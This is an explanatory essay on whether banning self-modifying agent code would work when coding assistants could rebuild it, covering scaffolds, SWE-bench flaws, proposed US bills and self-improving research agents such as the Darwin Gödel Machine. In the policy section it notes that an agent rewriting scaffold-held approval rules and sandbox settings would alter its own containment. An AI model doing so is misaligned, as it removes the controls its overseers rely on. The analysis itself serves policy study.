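# Banning self-modifying agent code when AI coding assistants can rewrite it

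## Models, scaffolds and agents that edit their own code

An AI agent is a language model joined to a program that lets the model take actions such as running commands, editing files and looking things up. Some agents can edit that program and then run the edited version. Lawmakers have proposed limits on self-improving AI, and one conceivable limit is a ban on publishing or possessing the code of such agents. The obvious objection is that a coding assistant (an agent for writing software, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex) could write the code again on request. The strength of this objection depends on how much of an agent's ability comes from the code and how much from the model.

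### Weights and scaffolds

A language model takes in text and produces more text. Its output depends on its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed unless someone trains the model again. The weights are stored as files, and anyone with a copy and large enough computers can run the model.

The companies behind the strongest models keep the weights on their own servers, where users send text in and get text back. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran five open-weight models on their own machines. The models had between 26 and 120 billion weights each, and one came from OpenAI. A developer can shut off a model that it hosts, but it cannot call back weights that other people have already downloaded.

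On its own, a model only produces text. If that text contains a command to delete a file, nothing happens to the file until another program runs the command. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) distinguish the model, which proposes actions, from the program around it, which checks them, carries them out and returns the results. This program is the scaffold. Because a model retains nothing from one call to the next, the scaffold also keeps a record of the work so far and sends it with each call.

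Many papers call the scaffold a "harness". Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, who read the source code of eleven coding agents, treat the two words as near-synonyms and define the thing as everything in an agent except the model. An agent is then a pair:

A = (S, M)

where S is the scaffold and M is the model with its weights. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, use the same pair in the opposite order, and split the scaffold into prompts (standing instructions to the model), memory, tools and control logic. The notation is worth having because either half can change while the other stays put. Put the same model into a different scaffold and the result is a different agent, which may do better or worse at the same task.

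### One turn of the simplest loop

The clearest scaffold to learn from is mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately bare coding agent from a group at Princeton and Stanford. Its makers explain the design in a tutorial, Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues, in *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*. Stripped to essentials, the program does this:

```
history = [instructions, task]
repeat:
    reply   = model(history)
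    command = extract_command(reply)
    if command is "exit": stop
    output  = run_in_shell(command)
    history = history + [reply, output]
```

Suppose the task is to fix an error in a file called main.py. The scaffold sends the model the task, along with instructions on how to mark a command and how to finish. The model might reply with a sentence of explanation and a shell command that prints the file. A shell is a text interface for giving commands to an operating system, and mini-SWE-agent uses a common one called bash. The scaffold finds the command by simple pattern matching, runs it, and adds the reply and the printed file to the history. Then it sends the whole history back to the model.

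With the file's contents in its input, the model can propose a command that changes the faulty line. On the next turn, it can propose running the program to check the repair. The loop continues until the model issues the exit command or the run reaches its cost or step limit. If a command hangs, the scaffold stops it after a set time and adds the error message to the history, where the model can respond to it like any other output. Each command starts in a new shell, so a change of directory does not carry over to the next turn, though file edits do.

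The agent class, which holds the loop, is some 100 lines long, according to the project's page on the Python package index, PyPI's *mini-swe-agent*. The environment, the model connection and the run script add "a bit more". The whole package is much bigger. Barbaste and colleagues put it at around 5,000 lines, and the programmer Simon Willison at around 9,000 (Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). These figures don't really conflict, because much of the package deals with matters outside the loop, such as support for several kinds of isolated environment, batch runs on benchmarks and a viewer for past runs. The tutorial's first version is a complete working agent in about 60 lines.

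The 60-line count somewhat understates the code involved, because the scaffold uses an existing library to reach the model and the shell for everything else. Bash and the programs installed with it can already search a codebase, edit a file and run a test, so the scaffold needs no code for these tasks. It does need a model that can use a shell well. According to mini-SWE-agent's PyPI page, its developers' earlier scaffold, SWE-agent, put much more emphasis on special tools in 2024, but better models have since made a lot of this unnecessary.

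### What larger scaffolds add

Commercial scaffolds are far larger. Barbaste and colleagues count more than 500,000 lines for Claude Code and about 1.1 million for Codex, though they warn that such counts compare poorly across programming languages. Their comparison shows where some of the extra code goes:

| Part | mini-SWE-agent | A larger scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| File tools | None; the model reads and edits files through the shell | Claude Code has 43 tools, with separate ones for reading, searching and editing files |
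| Context management | The history grows without limit | Mistral Vibe summarises the history once it passes a set length |
| Planning | None | Mistral Vibe has a mode in which the agent can write only to a plan file until the plan goes to review |
| Subagents | None | Claude Code can start helper agents, each with its own copy of the context, and combine their findings |
| Permissions | Limits on cost and number of steps | Codex applies policy rules, uses a model to review requests for approval, and confines commands in a sandbox |

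"Context" here means the text the model receives on a given call. Its length is limited, so on a long job the scaffold has to drop or condense some of it. A sandbox is an isolated environment in which a bad command can do little damage.

Coding agents with very different numbers of tools can have the same basic capabilities. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) examined the code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that they had from 0 to 37 tools. Yet every scaffold that let the model choose its own actions covered the same four tasks: reading, searching, editing and executing code. A scaffold may split these tasks among dozens of tools or handle them all through a single shell.

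Line counts are misleading in a similar way. According to Barbaste and colleagues, most of the bulk in the commercial products serves safety, user experience and extensibility rather than the completion of tasks. In OpenCode, a popular open-source coding agent, about three-fifths of the non-test source code is for its terminal, web and desktop interfaces and a kit for other developers. Someone who wanted only a working agent could leave most of that out, but not someone who wanted a product that thousands of engineers could safely use at work.

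### Editing software, editing the scaffold, changing the weights

People use "self-improving AI" for several quite different things. In the notation above, they differ in which half of the pair changes:

- **An agent that edits ordinary software.** Codex fixes a date error in a company's billing program. The agent is (S, M) before the job and (S, M) after it.
- **An agent that edits its own scaffold.** The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system, rewrites its own Python code and tests the new version on programming tasks. Here (S, M) becomes (S′, M). This is what "self-modifying agent" means: the agent edits its scaffold and then runs the edited version, while the weights stay fixed.
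- **An agent that retrains or replaces its own weights.** An agent attempts thousands of tasks, then starts a training run that updates its model on the attempts that succeeded. Here (S, M) becomes (S, M′).

Editing a scaffold is technically very close to editing other software, because a scaffold is ordinary software. Nothing in mini-SWE-agent's loop distinguishes main.py from the file that contains the loop. If the agent is given its own source directory as the task, the commands it would use to repair another program will alter its own. The agent becomes self-modifying only when the altered version runs. Ren and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of editing by whether an action affects the task or the agent's own configuration.

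They also require the change to last. The growing history in mini-SWE-agent's loop affects what the model does next, sometimes a great deal. But that history is gone when the task ends, and the next task starts from the same scaffold. So an agent that corrects itself halfway through a task has not modified itself in this sense.

Ren and colleagues count prompts and memory as parts of the scaffold, so by their definition an agent that saves lasting notes for its own later use has changed its scaffold. Ordinary products do this. Codex keeps a memory across sessions, and Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, writes reusable "skills" for itself, as Barbaste and colleagues report. A legal definition that covered every lasting change to a scaffold would include both these products and the research systems that rewrite their own program code.

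Changing a model's weights is harder than changing scaffold code because it requires access to the weights, a training program and usually a lot of computing power. An agent whose model runs on another company's servers has no weight files to alter. Ren and colleagues describe weight changes as slow, costly and general in their effects on the model, and scaffold changes as faster and easier to undo. A rule about scaffold code would not cover retraining unless it was written to include it.

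### How SWE-bench scores an agent

An edited scaffold may be worse than the one it replaces, so researchers usually run both on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. The best-known benchmark for coding agents is SWE-bench, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023.

SWE-bench takes its tasks from real bug reports and feature requests ("issues") on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Its creators collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests and kept only the cases in which at least one test failed before the change and passed after it, which left 2,294 tasks.

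The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the human repair, but not the tests. When it finishes, the benchmark applies its change and runs the tests that failed before the repair and passed after it, along with those that passed both before and after. A task counts as resolved only if all of these tests pass, and the agent's score is the percentage of tasks it resolves.

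Most published scores refer to SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks for unfair tests and vague descriptions. The sample is narrow. By Willison's count, 231 of the 500 tasks come from one project, the web framework Django. The SWE-bench team also runs a "Bash Only" ranking on the same 500 tasks, with every model inside mini-SWE-agent. This holds the scaffold S fixed and varies the model M, so differences in score reflect the models. In February 2026 the best model in that ranking resolved 76.8% of the tasks, which gives some idea of what such a simple loop can do. Comparisons that vary the scaffold instead help show how much of an agent's capability comes from the model.

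Scores on SWE-bench Verified should now be interpreted with caution. OpenAI stopped reporting them in February 2026, partly because some of the tests were flawed (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests import a function by a name that the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. The flawed tasks make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500, or 16%, so even a very capable agent would struggle to score far above 84% without prior knowledge of the answers.

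The other reason was contamination, meaning that some of the tasks and solutions were in the models' training data. OpenAI tested one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and for certain tasks all three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

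OpenAI first recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken too. By then, the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had reached 80.3%. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, the top model must have passed about a third of the broken ones. This is possible partly because some of the faulty tests are too lax and accept incomplete repairs.

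Overly strict tests lower scores, while lax tests and contamination raise them. Comparing two scaffolds that run the same model is more reliable than using a score on its own, since both face the same tests with the same weights. Contamination may still make scaffolds look less important than they are, because a model that can reproduce a repair from its training data depends less on a good scaffold to find one.

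## The argument that restricting the code would be futile

US lawmakers proposed several limits on self-improving AI in the second half of 2026, but none of the federal proposals bans a particular codebase. Most would regulate AI systems or what companies do with them, and one would only require government monitoring. A code restriction, meaning a rule against publishing, hosting or possessing particular agent code, is so far hypothetical but not far-fetched. If possessing self-modifying systems were banned, officials would have to decide how to treat the programs that make an agent self-modifying, some of which anyone can download.

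### What lawmakers have proposed

The broadest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on September 23, 2026. Their short summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying it. People who tried to evade the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

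The bill would also pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, "advanced" means trained with 10^25 or more operations. In the notation A = (S, M), that threshold applies to the model M, so a new scaffold S doesn't add to the count.

The bill includes self-modification in a list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists among these a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Del Schlangen, writing in the magazine Reason in November 2026, counts six such characteristics and reports that the bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with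 even one of them. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign to watch for. Schlangen's stricter account is probably the right one, because it is based on the bill's text, while Stan's is based on the sponsors' section-by-section summary.

Under a literal reading of the trait, any coding assistant with access to its own source arguably has the capacity to modify its own functions. Even mini-SWE-agent can edit its own loop. It is less clear how the bill would apply to someone who has only the code. A scaffold without a model is a set of text files that can't do anything intelligent, so a court might well decide that it is not an AI "system". It might decide otherwise if the owner also had an account with a model provider.

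The bill has been introduced in the Senate as S. 5493 but has not passed. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker AI rules. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

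Casar has since called for something narrower. In early November he posted "Ban RSI", short for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds still better AI. He then told a podcast that a "skinny bill" on the subject would be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republican support. The bill has no text yet. Asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill, which Schlangen notes uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it.

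The Human Control Over AI Act, from Representative Ro Khanna of California, was still a plan in late September 2026. Citing a CNBC report of Khanna's summary, Stan (2026) writes in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that the act would ban recursively self-improving models and models that alter their own basic goals or the controls meant to contain them and shut them down. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. The agency would also license the training and deployment of models, and employees who disabled safeguards or kill switches would face criminal penalties.

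Khanna's ban is about models, but much of a working agent's containment is in the scaffold. Codex's approval rules and sandbox, for example, are not in the weights. An agent that rewrote such rules would change its own containment without changing its model. Whether the ban would cover this depends on how the final text defines a model.

Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act in the summer of 2026. The bill would direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to track how far AI systems can develop new models on their own, but it would not ban anything (*Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Office of Rep. George Whitesides). Tests of new models before release would have to measure this ability directly. Federal evaluators could also ask developers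 for internal figures, including estimates of how much work AI completes without human review.

At the state level, a California senator introduced a package of bills on December 7, 2026, that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems, according to KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

For someone who works on agents, the four federal proposals would have quite different effects:

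| Proposal | Publishing scaffold code alone | Running an agent that edits its scaffold | Using AI to develop the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Unclear, since the ban covers "systems" | Probably banned | Banned if the system can automate or greatly speed up AI research |
| Casar's narrower bill | No text yet | No text yet | The stated target |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Not in Khanna's summary as reported | Depends on the definition of a model | Banned until an agency approves, if it counts as recursive self-improvement |
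| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, with federal monitoring |

An older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, comes closer to regulating publication. Developers who deploy an advanced AI system without complying with a federal testing programme would pay at least $1 million a day, and releasing an open-source system counts as deploying it, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. But here too, a system is "advanced" only above a threshold of computing power, so the bill probably would not cover a scaffold published without any weights.

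All of these proposals need to distinguish ordinary from dangerous self-improvement, and there is no agreed way to do so. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to tell recursive self-improvement from routine AI development, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. This difficulty gives a code restriction some appeal, because a court can establish whether a website hosts a listed program far more easily than whether a system has a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence.

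### Objections to the bills

Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, doubts that technical standards for self-improving AI would work, for reasons other than coding models' ability to rewrite banned code. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published on Hyperdimensional, starts from OpenAI's announcement that early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex had helped staff improve the training of later versions. Ball points out that no safety or security standards govern such work, but he opposes introducing any for now because he doubts that policymakers could design them well and thinks the attempt would probably make the labs' practices worse. He would prefer independent private bodies to verify that the labs follow their own published safety policies, perhaps as a condition of insurance.

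Someone could accept Ball's objection, which concerns what officials know, and reject the futility argument, or the reverse. If Ball's objection is sound, a badly designed code restriction could do harm even if nobody could rebuild the code. The futility argument would apply even if officials were fully informed.

Schlangen objects that the bill would prevent too much, which is nearly the opposite of calling it futile. The sponsors' own press release describes current models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI", which is one of the banned traits, so by their account the bill would outlaw systems already in use. Its criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

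Casar himself told reporters about an objection that is closer to the futility argument. Roll Call reports that some people, including some in the tech industry, resist a mandatory pause in the US without an international agreement. The likely reason is that developers in other countries would carry on. A pause would then be futile because the work continued elsewhere, whereas the argument about code is that the same program would come back in a new copy. The sponsors' response is to widen the ban. Their bill would have the new department work with the State Department on international agreements, and Khanna's would pursue enforceable agreements and targeted export controls.

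None of these critics argues that a coding model could simply write the restricted code again. The sponsors do not answer that argument directly either, but their summary suggests a reply. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence to include any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the banned capabilities. If an easily written scaffold would give a model those capabilities, the model already falls under the ban. A supporter of the bill can therefore accept that scaffold code is easy to replace, and treat this as a reason to regulate models.

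### The four premises

Set out in full, the futility argument runs as follows:

1. The scaffolds of self-modifying agents are small programs.
2. AI models that are already available can write working equivalents of them.
3. Most of an agent's capability lies in the model's weights, which a code restriction leaves alone.
4. The people whom lawmakers want to stop have access to such models and would use them to get round the restriction.

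Therefore, a code restriction would prevent little of what lawmakers want it to prevent.

The size of the code is the easiest of these to check, but it is the weakest evidence. A random 32-character password is shorter than any useful program, yet no model can reproduce it without having been given it. A short program can also be hard to reproduce if it contains something the writer doesn't know, such as a setting that its developers found only after months of trials. A long program may be easy to reproduce if every part is routine.

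Small size makes rebuilding more likely, because a model has less to write and the builder has less to check. This is some evidence that models can write equivalent code, but experiments can test that directly by giving a model a description and seeing whether the result works. Once those results are available, the code's size adds nothing to the argument, whether the models succeed or fail.

The remaining premises form two independent arguments for the conclusion. The replacement argument is that people who lose access to the code will regenerate it by having a model write a working equivalent. The weights argument is that losing the code would hardly matter even if nobody could regenerate it, because most of the agent's capability comes from the model.

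The replacement argument holds only if AI coding assistants can rebuild a banned agent and people have the access and the will to use them for it. A company that hosts a model can refuse requests to rebuild the agent and close the accounts of users who keep trying. Neither measure works on downloaded weights, so access is hardest to deny if open-weight models can rebuild the agent.

People who could rebuild restricted code would not necessarily do so. A law could forbid equivalents as well as copies, so that regenerating the code would still be illegal, though harder to detect. Most companies don't break the law merely because they could. The leading AI labs, the main targets of the federal bills, could rebuild the code most easily because they have the strongest models and the best engineers, but they also have the most to lose from a criminal investigation. The futility argument is therefore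 much more plausible for a determined individual, or for a group outside the law's reach, than for a large American company.

The weights argument depends on a comparison. Let S be the restricted scaffold, S₀ the best scaffold that remains legal, and q the quality of an agent's work. A restriction that worked perfectly would then remove

q(S, M) − q(S₀, M)

and no more, since everyone would still have the model M and a legal scaffold. If capability lies mostly in the weights, this difference is small.

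It could be larger than it looks for two reasons. First, a self-modifying agent may match an ordinary one at the start and outperform it after editing itself, so a fair comparison has to allow time for those edits. Second, the size depends on the choice of q. Lawmakers worry about systems that keep improving without human control, and a scaffold could add a good deal to that ability while adding little to a score on coding tasks.

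The weights argument also weakens the objection that a restriction would harm legitimate users. If self-modifying scaffolds add little to what an agent can do, restricting them has less benefit, but legitimate users also lose little.

### No effect, or too little effect

"Futile" can have a strong or a weak sense. Strong futility means that a restriction has no effect, because everyone who would have used the code gets an equally good equivalent just as soon. Weak futility means that a restriction has some effect, but too little to justify its drawbacks.

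Strong futility is false if the restriction causes even one researcher to give up or delays one project by a month, and few laws are futile in this sense. Evidence that models can rebuild the code cheaply doesn't establish strong futility, because some people won't try and others will take a while.

Weak futility is the claim worth arguing about, and assessing it requires estimating both the benefits and the costs of a restriction. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 people would run a certain agent if it were unrestricted, that a restriction stops 50 of them, and that each of the 50 would have caused an expected $100,000 of harm. The restriction then prevents $5 million of harm, which justifies it if enforcement and lost research cost society $1 million, but not if they cost $20 million. The other 950 people easily get round the restriction in both cases, so their success doesn't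 settle whether it is worth having.

The burden a ban imposes depends heavily on its wording. A ban on one named codebase imposes little burden, but it does not cover a rewritten version. A ban on everything that works in the same way would cover the rewritten version, along with a great deal of ordinary software, perhaps including Codex and Hermes. A narrow rule is therefore more exposed to the futility argument, and a broad rule to objections like Schlangen's. It is hard to see how a drafter could avoid both problems.

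### The cost of regeneration

How much a restriction hinders a particular person depends on what a replacement would cost. Let c be the cost of one attempt at rebuilding the code, v the cost of testing the result, and p the chance that the attempt works. The expected cost of regeneration is then

R = (c + v) / p

Each attempt costs c + v, whether or not it works. If attempts succeed independently with the same probability p, the builder needs 1/p attempts on average, so R = (c + v)/p.

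Suppose, using invented figures, that an attempt costs $40 in model fees (c) and $60 to test (v), and that one attempt in five succeeds (p = 0.2). The expected cost of a success is then ($40 + $60) / 0.2 = $500. About a third of builders would spend more than that, because the chance that the first five attempts all fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. About 11% would still not have succeeded after ten attempts, which cost $1,000.

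The chance of success, p, affects the expected cost, R, more than either of the two costs per attempt does. In the example, halving the model fees reduces R only from $500 to $400, while doubling p reduces it to $250. If p were 0.002, R would be $50,000 even though each attempt is cheap. If the model lacks knowledge that the code requires, p is zero and no number of attempts will succeed. Price cuts by AI companies therefore strengthen the futility argument less than improvements in the models' ability do.

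R is calculated as if attempts were independent. It is too high if a builder learns from each failure and so has a better chance the next time, and too low if a model makes the same mistake on every attempt.

The restriction stops a would-be user only if R is greater than the agent's value to that person. Someone who could have downloaded the code for nothing now faces a bill of $500, which may discourage a curious student but won't discourage a group that was already planning to spend thousands of dollars on running the agent. Once one builder has succeeded, others can copy the result, and if ten people share it, the average cost falls to $50. The law could forbid that sharing too, but officials would then be looking for a program whose text they had never seen.

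The formula also holds only if the builder can tell a working agent from a faulty one. If the test lets some faulty agents through, regeneration looks cheaper than it is. Suppose the test in the example passes every working agent but also a quarter of the faulty ones. An attempt then passes with probability 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.25) = 0.4. The builder stops after an average of 2.5 attempts and $250, but the agent that passed has only a 50% chance of working.

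Builders can't avoid this problem by running a standard benchmark, since incomplete repairs can pass even some of SWE-bench Pro's tests. Self-modifying agents are even harder to check, because a rebuilt agent may do well on its first tasks but break its own code or stop improving after several rounds of editing. To catch such a fault before relying on the agent, the builder would have to run it through those rounds in every test, which could make v far larger than c.

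## How self-modifying agents work and how much code they need

The argument that a ban would be futile starts from the premise that self-modifying agents are small programs. Researchers have published several of these agents, and the code that makes each one self-modifying is short. But running one takes much more than that code, and a single run of the best-known system cost about $22,000.

### One round of self-modification

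Researchers usually compare new self-modifying agents with the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which Zhang, Hu and colleagues introduced in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). It is named partly after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the rewrite was an improvement. In practice nobody can prove this about a change to a language-model agent, so the DGM tests each change on a benchmark instead. "Darwin" refers to evolution, because the system keeps its old versions and can build new ones from any of them.

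A run starts with one ordinary coding agent. Its model is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights stay fixed throughout. Its scaffold has two tools, a bash shell and an editor that can only view or overwrite whole files. Around this agent runs a loop:

```
archive = [initial_agent with its score]
repeat 80 times:
    parent = choose(archive)
    idea   = diagnose(parent, log of a failed task)
    child  = parent.edit(copy of parent's code, idea)
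    score  = test(child)
    if child can still edit code:
        archive = archive + [child with its score]
```

The first step is to choose a parent. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to a weight w:

w = s / (1 + n), where s = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5)))

Here α is the agent's benchmark score and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves half of its tasks has s = 0.5, while one that solves 20% has s ≈ 0.047. If neither has any children, the better agent is about ten times as likely to become a parent. Once the better agent has nine children that can still edit code, its weight falls to 0.05, and it is only slightly more likely to be chosen than the weaker agent with none. Strong agents are chosen most often early on, but weak ones always have some chance of being chosen.

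Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code, the log of a task that the parent failed, and the hidden tests for that task. It proposes one general improvement, written in the style of a GitHub issue. The parent then receives this issue and a copy of its own source code, so the job has the same form as a SWE-bench task. Because o1 sees the hidden tests, its proposal could reveal the answers. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and edits for this and found no sign of it.

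The DGM tests each edited copy, called a child, in stages to save money. Every child first attempts 10 tasks, which is enough to show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. A child goes on to a further 140 only if it solves over 40% of the first 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two.

Many edits break the agent. In the SWE-bench run, only about 41 of 80 children (51.3%) could still edit code. The system discards the rest and keeps every working child, including those that score worse than their parents.

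The DGM changes only the agent inside its loop. The loop, the archive and the rule for choosing parents stay as the researchers wrote them.

### Gains, ablations and cost

Over 80 rounds, the best score on tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes behind these gains were the kind a human developer might have tried. The editor could now show a range of lines and replace a piece of text without overwriting the whole file. The agent also began to make several attempts at each task and have a model pick the best one.

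To find out which parts of the system mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran versions with one part removed or changed, known as ablations. Each amounts to altering about one line of the loop above:

| Version | Change to the loop | SWE-bench score |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | None | 50.0% |
| No self-modification | The initial agent makes every edit | 39.0% |
| No archive | Only the latest working agent survives | 23.0% |
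| Greedy choice | The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% |

The archive of old versions made the biggest difference. Without it, one bad edit affected every later version, and the score barely moved from 20%. Even a low-scoring version can be worth keeping, since two of the winning agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents.

The label "no self-modification" is slightly misleading. The scaffolds in that version still changed and improved, but a fixed agent did all the editing rather than the improved agents. That version gained 19 percentage points, nearly two-thirds of the full system's 30. This is awkward for anyone drafting a ban on agents that edit themselves, because a strict definition would not cover a fixed agent that edits another agent's scaffold.

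The other 11 points are some evidence that having better agents make the edits helps. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because three repeat runs of the full system on Polyglot had a standard deviation of only 2.3 points. But the comparison doesn't control for spending, since the full run cost about $22,000 and each of the first two ablations cost about $10,000.

A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, so testing the 41 or so working child agents on 60 tasks each would cost over $14,000. Most of the budget probably went to testing edits rather than writing them.

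This search produces an ordinary program that anyone can copy and run with a different model. The evolved scaffold solved 59.5% of 200 SWE-bench tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up from 19.0% for the initial scaffold, and 33.0% with OpenAI's o3-mini, up from 23.0%. Anyone who has the evolved code therefore benefits from the search without paying for it. A person rebuilding the system from a description can write the loop and the initial agent, but must then pay for a new search or know what the first one found.

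### Versions that leave parts out

Later work built on the DGM, much of it on better ways to choose which agents to develop further. Other systems are more informative about how much code self-modifying agents need, because they work without something the DGM has.

SICA, the agent in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025), came out a month before the DGM and has a simpler loop. The best version so far makes the next edit, and the whole procedure fits in five lines of pseudocode. The benchmark score counts for half of a version's rating, and the money and time spent on each problem count for a quarter each. The agent has basic tools for opening, closing and overwriting files, and it can run shell commands.

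Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000 in total, SICA's score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53%. The score fell from 44% to 27% in round 13, then rose to 53% in round 14. With only 50 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points from chance alone, and the highest of 16 noisy scores probably overstates the agent's ability.

Robeyns and colleagues stopped the agent after five minutes on each problem, which they think lowered its initial scores. Much of the early improvement came from faster and cheaper file editing, including new tools that changed part of a file instead of overwriting it. On mathematics and science questions, where the underlying reasoning model already did well by itself, the agent's changes to its own code made little difference.

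SICA is good evidence that an agent can edit itself with simple file tools. It is weaker evidence that a small program is enough, because Robeyns and colleagues call the starting agent "sophisticated". Besides the file tools, it had three kinds of helper agent and an "overseer", a second model that checked every 30 seconds whether the agent was stuck.

Live-SWE-agent (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has no separate improvement phase. It is mini-SWE-agent with only the prompts changed, so the loop is the same. The new instructions explain how to write a tool, meaning a script that the agent can run later in the task. After each command, the agent receives a short prompt to consider whether a new tool would help.

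One such tool edits files and prints a warning if it can't find the text to replace. The standard shell command for this, sed, reports success even when it has changed nothing, so an agent can carry on as if it had fixed the bug. Another tool, which the agent wrote for a single task, displays library catalogue records in a readable form.

These prompts raised the SWE-bench Verified scores of all four models that Xia and colleagues tried. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the score rose from 70.6% to 75.4%, and the average cost per task rose from $0.56 to $0.68. That gain is much smaller than the DGM's, but it started from a much higher base and did not require paying for two weeks of search first.

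Whether Live-SWE-agent modifies itself is debatable. It writes new tools for itself and uses them, but these scripts are only for the current task. Under the test in the survey by Ren and colleagues, a change counts as self-improvement only if it lasts beyond the task. Live-SWE-agent would therefore qualify only if someone saved its tools for the next task, which would take a line or two of code.

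The most recent of these systems does without the benchmark, which was the expensive part of the DGM. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, a November paper whose authors include Schmidhuber, call their method ELITE, for "Explore-then-Integrate". Each generation goes as follows:

1. The model reads the agent's current source code and a short history of past edits, and proposes seven different improvements.
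2. The agent implements each proposal separately, always starting from the same parent, which gives seven children.
3. Automatic checks reject children that don't compile, lack a required interface or touch files they shouldn't.
4. The agent reviews the surviving children, reads the most promising edits in full, and writes one new version that combines the compatible ideas.
5. If this version passes a stricter set of checks, it replaces the parent. If not, the parent stays.

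In one generation, for example, one child made the shell tool report whether a command had failed, and another made it return very long output without timing out. The combined version did both. No step measures how many coding tasks any child can solve.

Ren, Rong and colleagues compared ELITE with the DGM on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, using the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the same starting agent. Two other benchmarks served as held-out tests, since neither method used them during the search. The scores are averages over three runs:

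| | Starting agent | DGM | ELITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 60.0% | 86.7% | 85.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (held out) | 64.0% | 63.3% | 73.3% |
| Polyglot (held out) | 64.0% | 62.7% | 69.3% |
| Task attempts used in the search | – | 810 | 0 |
| Time for the search | – | 43 hours | 4.9 hours |
| Cost of the search | – | $45 | $8 |

The DGM gained nearly 27 points on the benchmark that guided its search and nothing on the other two, which looks like overfitting. In the original DGM experiments, however, the agent that evolved on SWE-bench also doubled the initial agent's score on Polyglot. How well such gains transfer may depend on the model and on how much the starting agent can be improved. SWE-bench Pro also has many faulty tasks, which is another reason to give the held-out scores more weight.

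The "evaluation-free" method of Ren, Rong and colleagues still uses automatic checks. When they removed these checks, the agent's final score on SWE-bench Pro was 59.4%, slightly below its starting score. A self-modifying agent can apparently work without measuring how good its edits are, as long as something catches the edits that break it. The researchers still needed benchmarks afterwards to learn that the method had worked.

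The gains also came early. In the run examined most closely, the first accepted edit raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%, and the four later ones together added only 5 points. This is some reason to doubt that these loops lead to runaway improvement while the model's weights stay fixed, although ten generations on 60 tasks is a small sample and a score near the top of a benchmark has little room to rise.

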